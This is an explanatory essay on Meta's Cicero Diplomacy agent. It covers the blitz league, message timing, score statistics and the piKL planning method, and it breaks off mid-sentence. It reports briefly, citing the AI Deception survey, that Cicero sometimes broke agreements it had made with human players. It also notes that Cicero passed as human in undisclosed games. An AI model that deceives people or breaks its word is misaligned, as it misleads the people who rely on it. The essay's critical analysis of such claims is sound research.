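# What Cicero's blitz Diplomacy games show about long-term alliances and strategic messaging

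## What is Diplomacy, and what was claimed for Cicero?

Diplomacy is a board game about war and negotiation in Europe before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954, and it went on sale in the United States in 1959. Seven players each run one country, or power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The game has no dice, so the outcome depends on tactics, what the players agree to do, and whether they do it. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an AI agent that plays Diplomacy with people and negotiates with them in English. It had scored more than twice as much as its human opponents in an online league. Meta and much of the press also described it as building relationships, forming alliances and winning people over. A player can score well without doing these things, and the rules of the game help explain why.

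### The rules

The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each centre sustains one unit, an army or a fleet. According to the introduction for newcomers on webDiplomacy, the site where Cicero played, a player who gains a centre builds a new unit at the end of the year, and a player who loses one has to disband a unit. Russia starts with four units and every other player with three, which leaves twelve centres neutral. Players usually capture these in the first few moves. After that, they can gain centres only by taking them from each other.

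Play begins in 1901, and each game year has two negotiation turns, one in spring and one in fall. On each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs about anything they like. They can promise help, pass on what a neighbour told them, or lie, and no agreement is binding. Then all seven submit their orders simultaneously, one for each unit, so nobody can see whether a partner has kept a promise before acting. In winter the players build and disband units without talking. This is the full-press game. Much of the earlier AI work on Diplomacy used the no-press version, in which players send no messages.

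A player who holds 18 centres wins the game outright and takes all of the points, but this is uncommon. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, after at most sixteen negotiation turns. If nobody had won by then, sum-of-squares scoring divided the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres, so a player with ten centres earned four times as much as a player with five.

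All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a region, so a single unit that attacks an occupied region fails. To succeed, it needs support from a second unit, which is ordered to stay where it is and add its strength to the attack. The second unit may belong to another player, and much of the bargaining in Diplomacy is about support between players.

Suppose Germany has an army in Belgium, which is a supply centre. France has an army next door in Burgundy, and England has a fleet in the North Sea, which also borders Belgium. If France attacks alone, the two armies are equally strong and the attack fails. So the French player writes to the English player, who promises that the fleet will support the move from Burgundy to Belgium. If England keeps the promise, France attacks with a strength of two against one and the German army has to retreat. If this happens in the fall, France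 gains a centre. If England orders anything else, the attack fails. England might instead sail the fleet into the English Channel, ready to attack the French port of Brest on the next turn. France would learn of this only when everyone's orders were revealed. Players use the word "stab" for an attack on someone who believed the attacker was an ally.

Even a loyal ally may not be enough, so France also needs a decent guess about what Germany will do. Germany could attack England's North Sea fleet from Holland. A unit under attack can't support another, so players say the attack has cut the support. *Introduction to Diplomacy* works through such a case with a fleet in the English Channel. Germany could also order its army in the Ruhr to support the one in Belgium, which would make it two against two.

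France could have managed without England if it had had a second army next to Belgium. But a player with only a few units and neighbours on several sides can seldom place two units near one point without leaving another undefended. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced Cicero, explains that equal support on both sides usually ends in a standoff, so players often make little headway alone. The rulebook from Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, states, "In order to survive, a player needs help from others." It adds that anyone who wants to win must eventually stand alone, so any alliance may end in betrayal.

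England gained no territory from helping France into Belgium, so the English player will normally want something in return, perhaps that France keep its fleet out of the Channel or support England into Norway next year. Exchanging favors over several turns can begin to turn a one-turn bargain into an alliance.

### Cicero and its score

Computers had already beaten the best humans at chess, Go and poker, where talking to the opponent doesn't help. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can in principle become unbeatable by playing against copies of itself. This doesn't carry over to Diplomacy, where a program trained only against itself may develop habits that no human shares, leaving human players no reason to ally with it. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen an agent trained by pure self-play do badly in no-press games with several humans. For Cicero, they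 kept the learning tied to records of how people play.

Cicero joins a dialogue model to a planning module. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). Meta's team first trained it on text from the internet and then on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy.net. The planning module uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what the other players will do, and it picks Cicero's moves. The two parts are connected by the intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the person it is writing to. If the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the dialogue model may produce "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Filters then throw out drafts that are nonsense, contradict the intent, or would give away too much to an enemy. Noam Brown, one of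 the researchers, said in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that "the dialogue model is not responsible for the plans."

Cicero is a 2022 system whose language model is small by later standards and can only play Diplomacy. Its limits are worth studying because people made large claims about it, but those limits are not evidence about what the language models of 2026 can or can't do.

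Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, where each negotiation turn lasted five minutes. Cicero played against 82 people, and Meta did not tell them that one of the players was an AI. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more. Over 72 hours of play it sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game.

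That is the result as Bakhtin and colleagues reported it, but some later accounts got details wrong. According to a commentary in The Conversation, Cicero was "beaten by around 10% of the humans it played against", but its league ranking doesn't show how many players beat it. Engadget's *Add 'Diplomacy' to the list of games AI can play* put Cicero second out of 19 in "a 5-game league tournament". The league did include a tournament, but that had eight games and 21 participants, and Cicero came first. The second place was its ranking among regular players. Neither error makes Cicero look much better or worse than it was, and the claims about relationships matter more.

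### What Meta and the press claimed

In its announcement, Meta (2022) wrote that Cicero negotiated so effectively that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". Meta gave no figures for this there, such as how often people supported Cicero compared with how often they supported each other. Cicero's average score doesn't establish that people preferred working with it, because a player can also do well in Diplomacy when two neighbours are fighting each other, or by ordering units better than anyone else.

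Meta also said in its announcement that Cicero could work out that it would need a particular player later in the game, and then "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". This is hard to reconcile with the *Science* paper, published the same week. Bakhtin and colleagues conceded in the paper that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the course of a game.

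On the project's main page, Meta wrote that Cicero could "form alliances and coordinate plans", and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called it "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI". Meta supports these claims there with annotated conversations. In one, Cicero plays Austria, and Italy asks whether to attack Turkey or head west. Cicero recommends the "lepanto", a well-known plan in which Italy ships an army into Turkish territory. Italy is willing but says it will need help in 1902, and Cicero replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" Meta comments that the plan commits Italy to "a clear partnership from which both stand to gain".

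The exchange is a good piece of negotiation, but Bakhtin and colleagues also print it in their paper and explain in the caption that Cicero was talking to one of the paper's authors in a test game. So the best-known example of Cicero making an ally doesn't come from the 40 league games. The conversation also ends at the promise, and Meta published it without the orders for 1902, which would help show whether the two players went on to cooperate.

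The same caution applies to the video clips about Cicero's play that Meta posted on a separate page. Meta praises Cicero's "patience, focus and empathy" in one caption and describes it using "relationships with other players to keep its ally, Adam, in check" in another. The people on screen are Meta researchers and Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who co-authored the paper. They are well placed to judge an agent's play, but they knew what they were playing with, and the clips were selected.

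Newspapers and technology sites mostly repeated the claims. Engadget quoted the line about people favouring Cicero, and Freethink headlined its article *Diplomacy game AI can negotiate, form alliances, and persuade people*. The Washington Post, in *Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game* (2022), credited Cicero with "negotiation, trickery and forethought" and reported that its ability to "think multiple steps ahead of opponents" worried experts. A more cautious commentary in Communications of the ACM, written three days after the announcement, called the implications for AI "not yet clear" and said they might not be for a long time.

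In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating agents at the University of Southern California, called the work impressive but questioned how much of Cicero's success came from its dialogue and how much from its strategic planning. He noted that experts had rated about 10% of its messages as inconsistent with its plan or with the state of the game. That figure slightly overstates the problem, since Bakhtin and colleagues had the experts rate messages before the filters removed the worst ones. But Gratch's question still stands, because Meta could already build an agent that beat people at Diplomacy without sending messages. Brown told Popular Science that an earlier Meta agent had finished first in a league of no-press games, in which players can't communicate. Jonathan Kummerfeld, Denis Peskoff, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues later ran two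 dozen more games to separate the effects of tactics and communication, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024).

### Three horizons

Words like "alliance" and "relationship" can cover very different lengths of time, so it helps to distinguish coordination within one turn, an alliance over many turns of one game, and reputation carried from one game to the next.

The attack on Belgium is an example of coordination within one turn. Two players exchange messages, and their orders then show whether they coordinated. Evidence of this is easy to collect because the messages and orders are recorded.

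An alliance over many turns is harder to recognise. An agent that strikes the best bargain on offer every spring and fall, with whoever is useful, might collect a dozen supports from five different players in a game and never have an ally. A count of successful bargains would still make it look like an excellent partner. Allies often show themselves on a turn when they pass up a gain. Meta's announcement gives the example of a player who accepts less now to keep an ally who could help them into a better position later. Finding an alliance in the records therefore means following the same two players from year to year, and looking most closely at the turns when one could have gained by stabbing the other.

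Players can carry a reputation from one game to the next only if they can recognise each other when they meet again. They may then be readier to trust someone who kept faith in an earlier game, and warier of a habitual traitor. A long alliance within one game tells us little about this, since a player may behave differently when the other side will remember it in later games. Cicero's league hid usernames during games, so players could not recognise Cicero by name and trust it more because it had kept a promise in an earlier game.

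## How did the blitz league work, and did the clock help or hinder Cicero?

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the league's five-minute negotiation turns let players finish a game within two hours. A game could have at most 16 of these turns, or 80 minutes of negotiation. Cicero played for 72 hours in total, an average of 108 minutes a game, so about half an hour of each game went to other things, presumably mostly the retreat and winter turns.

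As in winter, the players could not talk during retreats. A retreat turn follows any spring or fall turn in which an attack has driven out a unit, and the unit's owner either moves it to a neighbouring region or disbands it. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the technical appendix to the *Science* paper, describes this silence as a standard rule. The rule matters more when turns are short. If England wants a promise that France won't build a fleet in Brest this winter, the two have to settle it in the fall, in the same five minutes they have to arrange that turn's attacks.

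Five minutes is quick even for live play. Hood (2022), in *Diplostrats Features New WebDip Interface*, reported on a "Speed Press" game for a Diplomacy hobby site in which negotiation periods lasted five minutes instead of the normal fifteen. kgray (2022), in *Announcing the 2022 Virtual Diplomacy League*, invited webDiplomacy's users to live games with fifteen-minute turns. Players in that league had three times as long even though they talked over voice chat, which is usually faster than typing. At that pace, sixteen turns would take four hours.

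### How much can players say in five minutes?

A player has 300 seconds per turn to deal with six opponents, or 50 seconds for each. In those 300 seconds the player has to read each opponent's messages, decide what to do, type replies and enter orders.

Cicero's roughly 130 messages a game come to about eight a turn, or 1.4 to each partner. Bakhtin and colleagues report an average of 292 messages a game, counting both sent and received, which is about three per partner per turn. So a typical conversation consisted of an offer, an answer and perhaps one more line. France and England could arrange the attack on Belgium that way, since it takes one request and one promise. They would need more messages if England asked for something in return and France wanted to know what Germany had been saying. Over a whole game, though, two players who wrote to each other at the average rate would exchange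 nearly 50 messages.

These figures assume that every game lasted sixteen turns and that Cicero always had six people to write to. The first assumption is nearly right. Brown and colleagues report that the first two game years, which contain four negotiation turns, made up 25.5% of the turns on which Cicero could talk, which implies an average of 15.7 turns a game. The second is less accurate, because eliminations left Cicero with fewer partners late in a game, so it must have sent each surviving player somewhat more than 1.4 messages a turn. The number also varied a lot around the average, because a neighbour in the middle of a joint attack needs more messages than a player on the far side of the map. Brown and colleagues' chart of 17 of the games shows that Cicero tended to write longer messages in 1901 and 1902, when players first approach each other.

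### Who was playing?

Neither the *Science* paper nor its supplement explains how the league recruited its players. Some hobbyists were already choosing games with five-minute turns and written negotiation by June 2022, two months before Cicero's first league game. Hood's report from that month covers one such game in the Nexus Leagues, which ran on Discord. The game's featured player, Markus Zijlstra, also co-wrote the Cicero paper, but the report doesn't connect the Nexus Leagues with the league that Cicero entered.

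For an earlier project, Meta paid people to play in the Meta Speedboat Tournament, a series of anonymous no-press games on webDiplomacy that began in December 2021 and also had five-minute turns. Players earned an hourly rate through Appen, a company that hires people to produce and check data for AI, plus $10 for each game they finished. It would help to know whether the blitz league also paid its players, because paid recruits may be new to fast games. Newcomers would be easier to beat than hobbyists who have learned to manage six conversations against a clock, and the reasons would have little to do with negotiation.

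Meta kept Cicero's presence in these games secret, although webDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that they can play against AI agents in certain modes. Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and that they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In Meta's earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to work out which power was the agent so they could attack it. Meta told the league's players about Cicero once the research was over, and asked for their consent before publishing conversations.

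According to Bakhtin and colleagues, no message sent during Cicero's 40 games indicated that a player thought they were dealing with an AI. After one game, a player suggested in chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread.

### How Meta fitted Cicero to the clock

Cicero was slow for a blitz game. Brown and colleagues report that it took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, depending on the length of the conversation so far and the number of units the two players had. This was partly because Cicero discarded much of what it wrote. In the league games, the classifiers for detecting nonsense rejected 53% of its drafts, and other filters removed more.

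If a single machine had written Cicero's eight messages a turn one after another, it would have needed between 80 seconds and four minutes of each five-minute turn. It would probably have taken even longer, because Cicero normally dropped its draft and started again whenever anyone sent it a message, so that its next message would reflect the new information. In blitz games, messages often arrived faster than Cicero could finish a reply, so an agent that restarted every time might never have sent one.

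Meta gave each of Cicero's six conversations its own machine, while a seventh kept its orders up to date. The machine writing to France started over if France sent a new message, but not if Germany did. Brown and colleagues describe a machine with eight graphics processors, the chips that run neural networks. If all seven machines were the same, Cicero used 56 of these chips to play one side. With this arrangement, it could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds.

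The team also saved time on planning. When no new message had come in, Cicero reused its existing plan for its next message. After its first message of a turn, it kept its list of likely moves and added ten more possibilities for itself and for each player who had written in the meantime. It searched for good moves only for the current turn and used a model of human play to predict the turns after that.

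Cicero also had to decide when to write and to whom. Meta trained a scheduler on human games to predict whether a player would write to each of the others and how long the player would wait first. The game records included the times of messages but not when turns began and ended, so the scheduler could not properly learn about deadlines. It often scheduled messages for the last moments of a turn or after the turn was over. The team therefore used only its prediction of whether a player would write. If it predicted a message, Cicero sent one after 15 seconds or after the time it took to plan and write, whichever was longer.

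Getting the number of messages right was also difficult. A player who seldom writes will find few allies, but a language model that writes a great deal can drift into nonsense. An odd rhythm might also have shown that Cicero wasn't human. Brown and colleagues found that the top-rated 5% of players in the human records sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average, so an agent that copied the average would have been too quiet. They added rules to make Cicero start more conversations. In 1901 and 1902 it tried to write to every player at the start of every turn. In any year, it also tried to write to a player if its initial plan for the turn had the two of them supporting each other's units, carrying each other's armies across the sea, or attacking the same enemy. After 1902 this second rule gave Cicero a reason to write to somebody on about two turns in three, although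 the opening messages it prompted made up less than 16% of all the messages Cicero sent in those years.

### What Cicero gained from five-minute turns

People have to hold their conversations one at a time. Someone who spends three minutes of a five-minute turn settling an attack with one neighbour has two minutes left for the five other players, who may already have made plans without them. Cicero could talk to everyone at once, because each of its machines handled the conversation with one player for the whole turn.

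At 15 to 30 seconds a reply, Cicero could have sent each partner between ten and twenty messages a turn, but it sent only 1.4 on average. Brown and colleagues found that it received about as many as it sent. The advantage of its speed was that nobody had to wait while it dealt with somebody else.

Brown and colleagues tested whether sending more messages helped Cicero by running simulated games without humans. Against six copies of an agent that imitated how people move and write, one copy of Cicero scored 32.0% in its quieter form and 50.4% with the sending rules from the league, which led to about four times as many messages. The gain nearly vanished when the six opponents were copies of Cicero. In those games the talkative version scored 15.7%, where an equal share would be 14.3%, and the difference could be due to chance.

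The researchers' explanation is that friendly players in the human records tend to write to each other a lot, so the imitation agents learned to treat anyone who sent many friendly messages as a friend. Frequent contact might sway human players too, but surely not as much, and they can read what the messages say. The simulations are therefore some evidence that Cicero's frequent messages helped it in the league, but they don't show how much.

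Cicero may have benefited more from having time to think about the board than from having time to write. In the Speedboat games, people had five minutes just to work out their orders. The blitz players had to fit up to six conversations into the same five minutes. A player with ten units who is still bargaining 20 seconds before the deadline can easily leave a centre undefended. Cicero's seventh machine worked on its orders while the other six handled the talking, so negotiation took no time away from tactics. This is an inference from the format, since Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how much worse Cicero's opponents played because they were rushed. But if it is right, some of Cicero's lead came from its opponents' hurried orders, and it would have had that part of the lead even if its messages had persuaded nobody.

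Time pressure may also have helped Cicero get away with its mistakes. Despite the filters, it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these didn't make people suspicious because everyone was short of time and humans occasionally make similar mistakes.

The supplement includes an example from a game against one of the authors. Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move its army out of Venice and bring another one in from Apulia. Italy agreed. Later Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy was planning to hold there. Italy objected that Cicero had suggested the move, then immediately asked whether Cicero wanted support into the Aegean. The author knew Cicero was a program. A stranger in the league might well have taken the contradiction for a slip by someone managing six conversations,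 and gone back to discussing orders as Italy did.

With more time, the stranger could have asked what Cicero meant. Bakhtin and colleagues write that explaining an error is difficult for the agent and can lead it to make more. They also found that the dialogue model copied the style of its own earlier messages, so one short or incoherent message made others more likely. Such a problem has little chance to grow in a three-line conversation. The dialogue model could also take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which had to cover the board position and recent orders as well as the messages. Longer negotiations would have filled that space sooner and pushed out more of what the players had said earlier.

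Cicero's mistakes could damage its alliances even if nobody suspected an AI, because a player who took it for a careless human might look for a better ally. The league's secrecy held up, but we can't tell from that how much goodwill Cicero lost through its errors.

### What the short turns cost it

In a single conversation, Cicero was often slower than a person. A human who reads "Support me into Belgium?" can type "yes" in a few seconds, but Cicero waited at least 15. A reply that takes 30 seconds uses a tenth of the turn. The delay also grew with the length of the conversation and the number of units, so Cicero tended to be slowest late in a game it was winning.

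Cicero was particularly weak at the end of a turn. Human players can watch the countdown and save a question or a lie for the last half-minute. Cicero had a poor sense of how much time remained, and it could not answer a message that arrived 10 seconds before the deadline.

Splitting the conversations between machines also made the messages "slightly stale", as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Cicero is playing England, and one machine is writing to promise France the support of the North Sea fleet when Germany offers England a better deal. That machine finishes its message without taking the offer into account, while the machine in charge of orders may already have assigned the fleet elsewhere. France would receive a promise that Cicero no longer planned to keep, and unless a later message corrected it, the broken promise would look like a stab. Brown and colleagues don't say how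 often anything like this happened. The human players had a milder form of the same problem, since someone halfway through a message to France hasn't read Germany's latest message either.

With longer turns, Meta could have let Cicero search more moves before each message and restart its drafts whenever new information arrived. But the extra time might not have made Cicero better at building alliances. Some of its shortcuts were meant to save time, but its failure to account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game came from its design.

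Moving from five-minute to fifteen-minute turns would shrink the handicaps on both sides. A 30-second delay would take up about 3% of the turn, and the humans would have time to write to everyone, check their orders and question anything that sounded odd. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that longer negotiation periods "could provide an even further challenge" for an AI, because players usually negotiate in more detail when they have the time. This prediction is believable, though they had no slower league games to test it against. Meta had already offset much of Cicero's slowness by using more machines, while the human players had no similar way to make up for theirs. On balance, the five-minute limit probably helped Cicero, most of all by sparing it long conversations in which a partner asks for reasons and remembers the answers.

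## How much can forty games show?

Cicero's average score of 25.8% is the main evidence that it played well in the league. The score is well above what an ordinary player would get, but it comes from only 40 games. It also doesn't show who helped whom, so it is much weaker evidence about alliances than about results.

### From supply centres to a score

Suppose the seven players hold these supply centres at the end of 1908:

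| Power | Centres | Centres squared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 100 | 42.0% |
| Turkey | 8 | 64 | 26.9% |
| England | 6 | 36 | 15.1% |
| Germany | 5 | 25 | 10.5% |
| Russia | 3 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Italy | 2 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Austria | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 34 | 238 | 100% |

France's score is 100 divided by 238, or 42.0%. It has two more centres than Turkey but scores 15 percentage points more. If the two are allies and France takes two of Turkey's centres on the last turn, France's score rises to 56.7% and Turkey's drops to 14.2%.

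A player's score also depends on how the others divide the rest of the map, which can change through wars the player never joined. A player with eight centres scores 36.0% if two opponents hold five centres each and the other four hold four each, but only 15.9% if two opponents hold thirteen each and everyone else is out.

The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so if Cicero averaged 25.8%, its six opponents had to average (100 − 25.8) / 6, or 12.4%. Comparing the two averages therefore adds no information beyond Cicero's own score. A more useful baseline is an equal share, 1/7 or 14.3%, which Cicero could expect if it played no better than its opponents. It earned about 1.8 times that.

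Meta AI's *AI GAMEPLAY* page repeats the claim that Cicero achieved "more than double the average score of the human players". By the same arithmetic, this is true of anyone who averages more than 25%. Cicero's average was 0.8 points above that, or about 33 points in total over 40 games. If Cicero had instead been eliminated in one game where it scored 35%, the claim would have been false.

### Who finished above Cicero?

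In their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues list each player's average score in Cicero's games and how many of those games they played. Cicero came 10th of 83. Six of the nine people above it played only one game, scoring between 35% and 49%.

It is reasonable to leave people who played only one game out of a ranking, since one good game can put anybody at the top. Cicero was fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, which is where the "top 10%" comes from, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The choice of cut-off hardly matters, because Cicero would have been third of 34 with a minimum of three games and third of 24 with a minimum of four.

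The exact rankings are less certain. Among the regulars, one human finished above Cicero, averaging 35.1% over 11 games. The next human regular averaged 24.5% over six games and would have overtaken Cicero by scoring eight percentage points more in one of them.

Of the 82 humans, 37 met Cicero only once. Thirteen of those 37 scored nothing, and more than half scored under 3%. The 18 humans who played at least five games averaged 14.4%, almost exactly an equal share. The remaining 64 averaged 10.0%. Measured against an equal share, the points Cicero gained over the 40 games nearly match the points these less frequent players lost.

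This fits the suspicion that people new to fast games were easy to beat. But the totals don't show who beat them, since the regulars may have taken centres from the newcomers and then lost other centres to Cicero. People who did badly may also have stopped playing, which would make the less frequent players look weak regardless of their experience.

The ranking is also slightly unfair to the humans, because each of them had Cicero as one of their six opponents, while Cicero never played against itself.

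### How uncertain is the average?

Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error for the 25.8%. To calculate one, we need the standard deviation, which measures how much Cicero's score varied from game to game. The paper and its supplement report only averages. Bakhtin and colleagues have put the data behind their figures and tables online, and scores from the individual games would give us the standard deviation. Without those scores, we have to assume a value.

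A standard deviation of 20 to 30 points is plausible for Cicero's scores. The scores of the 37 people who played once have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and Cicero's probably varied more because its average was higher. A better comparison is Diplodocus, an agent that *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested in no-press games with five-minute turns. One version averaged 27% over 50 games, with a standard error of 4 points. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games, so that version's scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points.

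*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier agent, SearchBot, averaged 26.6% over 116 games, with a standard error of 3.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 34. But most of those games had 24-hour turns, and SearchBot won 16 of them outright. An outright win scores 100%, which widens the spread of results. Meta's simulated games are more like the league's because they also ended in 1908. In 280 of them, a version of Cicero played against six agents that imitated human players, and it also happened to average 25.8%. This version had a weaker value function, the part that estimates each player's final score from the board. If the margin of 1.5 points in the supplement is one standard error, the standard deviation was about 25.

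For 40 games, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of 40. That gives 6.2 points for a standard deviation of 20, 7.7 for 25 and 9.3 for 30. If the standard deviation is 25, Cicero's long-run average against similar opponents could plausibly lie between about 18% and 34%.

Even the low end of that range is above 14.3%, an equal share. The margin would include 14.3% only if the standard deviation exceeded 37 points, which would require Cicero's results to swing between outright wins and almost nothing. So it is fairly safe to conclude that Cicero was better than the average player it met. The games don't establish that it would score twice as much as its opponents in the long run, because an agent with a true average of 22% could easily have produced the same result.

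The games also don't show whether Cicero was better or worse than the best human regular. If that player's scores varied as much as Cicero's, an average over 11 games has a margin of error of about 15 points. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their results "do not conclusively demonstrate that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players", even though each version of Diplodocus had played ten more games than Cicero.

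### Repeat opponents and unequal countries

The margin above is calculated as if the 40 games were separate tests, but many of the same people played in several. The 18 human regulars filled 129 of the 240 human seats, and two of them played 11 games each. If a few regulars happened to play in a way that suited Cicero, they would have raised its score repeatedly. The true margin is therefore wider if the claim is about Diplomacy players in general rather than this league.

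The Cicero rankings use plain averages. For the Diplodocus tournament, the researchers also calculated Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of a player's opponents and for the country played. Some countries have better starting positions than others. In past games on webDiplomacy, Gray and colleagues found that humans averaged 11.0% as Austria and 18.2% as Turkey, with the other five countries in between.

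Forty games can't be shared equally among seven countries, so Cicero must have played some more often than others, but this can't have made much difference. If it had played France and Turkey, the two strongest, ten times each and the others four times each, an average human would have scored about 15.3% in its place. Even playing all 40 games as Turkey would raise that only to 18.2%. When Gray and colleagues adjusted SearchBot's score for the countries it had played, its average rose from 26.6% to 26.9%.

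SearchBot's results also show that 16 games are too few to measure precisely how well an agent plays a single country. In 16 games as each, it averaged 38.0% as England and 14.6% as Turkey, with standard errors of 10 and 7 points, although humans usually do much better as Turkey. Cicero played fewer than six games per country on average, so the league can't show whether it was better at, say, working with neighbours as Austria than at defending a corner of the map as Turkey.

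### The eight-game tournament

Cicero won the league's tournament, which had eight games and 21 participants. Nobody could play more than six games, and Bakhtin and colleagues explain that each participant's rank depended on the average of their best three.

This rule favours people who play often and have a few very good games. Suppose one player scores 50%, 45%, 30%, 5%, 0% and 0%, while another scores 30% every time. The first player averages 21.7%, well below the second, but gets 41.7% under the tournament's rule and finishes ahead. If allies had betrayed the first player in the three bad games, that score would have been no lower.

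Cicero also had less competition in the tournament than the number of participants might suggest, because at least ten of the 21 can't have played the three games needed for a full score. The eight games had 56 seats, and six participants filled at least 30 of them by playing five or more games each. That left at most 26 seats for the other 15. The tournament took place within the league, so it doesn't independently confirm the league result. Winning it was a real achievement, but it adds little evidence beyond the 40-game average.

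### How many chances for an alliance?

It makes sense to count pairs of players when judging a claim about alliances. Cicero had six opponents in each of 40 games, which gives at most 240 pairings with a human. Fewer could have become long alliances, because some players were eliminated early and some pairs, such as England and Turkey, start at opposite ends of the map and can do little for each other in the opening years.

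The pairings within a game also affect each other. If Cicero, playing France, joins England against Germany, that decision makes England an ally and Germany an enemy. Treating these as two independent observations would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Counting each game as one observation is safer, but that leaves only 40.

Suppose Cicero kept the same ally for at least four game years in 12 of the 40 games. That would be 30% of games, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 44%.

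The same records could also show how Cicero's alliances compare with those between humans. Each game contains 15 pairs of human players, or 600 across the league, who faced the same short turns and the same final year. If human pairs stayed together much longer than pairs that included Cicero, that would count against its reputation as an ally, even though its scores were high.

Bakhtin and colleagues count how often players supported one another's units, but they report no measure of how long any alliance lasted. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, used transcripts from the Cicero games and found broken agreements that the *Science* paper had not reported. These examples show that Cicero sometimes broke its word, but working out how often would also require counting the promises it kept. Researchers could do this without new games, since the moves and many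 of the messages already exist.

### What would more games settle?

More games would narrow the margin of error on Cicero's score, but halving it takes four times as many. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a margin of 3 points would take about 270 games, or some 480 hours of play at the league's pace. That could be enough to settle whether Cicero earns twice its opponents' average. It would also give nearly 40 games with each country and make any count of alliances more precise.

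But more games of the same kind would not settle Gratch's question about dialogue and strategy, because each league game tests both at once. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* also treats the question as unresolved by the original work. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% against humans without sending any messages, so an average of about 26% is not by itself a sign of skilled negotiation. This doesn't show that Cicero's messages were useless, because nobody else could talk in the Diplodocus games either.

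To find out what the messages contributed, researchers have to change only the agent's messages. Meta did this in its simulations against imitation agents, where the quieter Cicero's 32.0% fell to 13.7% when it sent no messages. With 280 games for each version, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

Yet Cicero did at least as well, averaging 35.8%, when the team removed the filters that catch nonsense. A version with no filters at all, whose messages were also no longer tied to its planned moves, scored 35.5%. Bakhtin and colleagues saw no effect of the messages' content on these agents, so the simulations can't show what Cicero gained from its wording when it played people.

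A larger sample cannot make up for what the league's rules exclude, such as alliances that last beyond 1908 and reputations carried from one game to the next.

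## Did Cicero plan its messages beyond the current turn?

Cicero chose its moves by estimating how they would affect its final score, which could be game years away. It judged its messages only by how it expected them to affect other players' moves that turn. Its statements about later turns, including offers of long alliances, came from imitating people.

### How a plan became a message

Suppose Cicero is playing France and has sent England a message requesting support from the North Sea fleet for the French army's move from Burgundy into Belgium. England replies, "Sure, happy to help." Cicero must then predict whether England will order that support.

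The prediction starts from the anchor policy, which comes from a language model. Meta trained this model on human games to predict every player's orders from the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations. Given England's reply, the policy might assign an 80% chance to support and a 20% chance to the fleet moving into the English Channel instead.

A model that only imitates people is easy to fool. In their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which the model gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the model switched to predicting Belgium with 85% confidence. According to the researchers, people normally write such a thank-you only after a real agreement, so the model took the message as a sign of one.

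Cicero therefore corrects the prediction with an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that people play roughly as the anchor policy predicts but lean towards moves that benefit them. It treats each turn as a small game of its own, in which player *i* tries to maximise

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

Here π_i is the player's policy, the probability of each set of orders the player might submit this turn, and π_−i is the policies of everyone else. u_i is the player's expected final score under these policies, and τ_i is the anchor policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the player favours moves that are unlikely under the anchor policy. λ, the anchor strength, sets the penalty for departing.

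If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy under this formula makes each move's probability proportional to its anchor probability times e^(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected score. Suppose sailing into the Channel would score England 0.03 more than supporting France, on a scale where a solo win is 1. With λ at 0.3, the predicted chance of the Channel move rises from its anchor probability of 20% to 22%. At 0.03 it rises to 40%, and at 0.003 it becomes almost certain.

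Because the kind of person playing England is unknown, Cicero averages over six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, scaled to how unpredictable the position is. It never labels a message as a lie. If a player would gain a lot by breaking a promise, piKL assigns the breach a higher probability. Cicero does a separate calculation for each opponent because Germany, for example, can't react to a private conversation between France and England.

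Next Cicero chooses its own move. It takes the set of orders a_i with the highest value of

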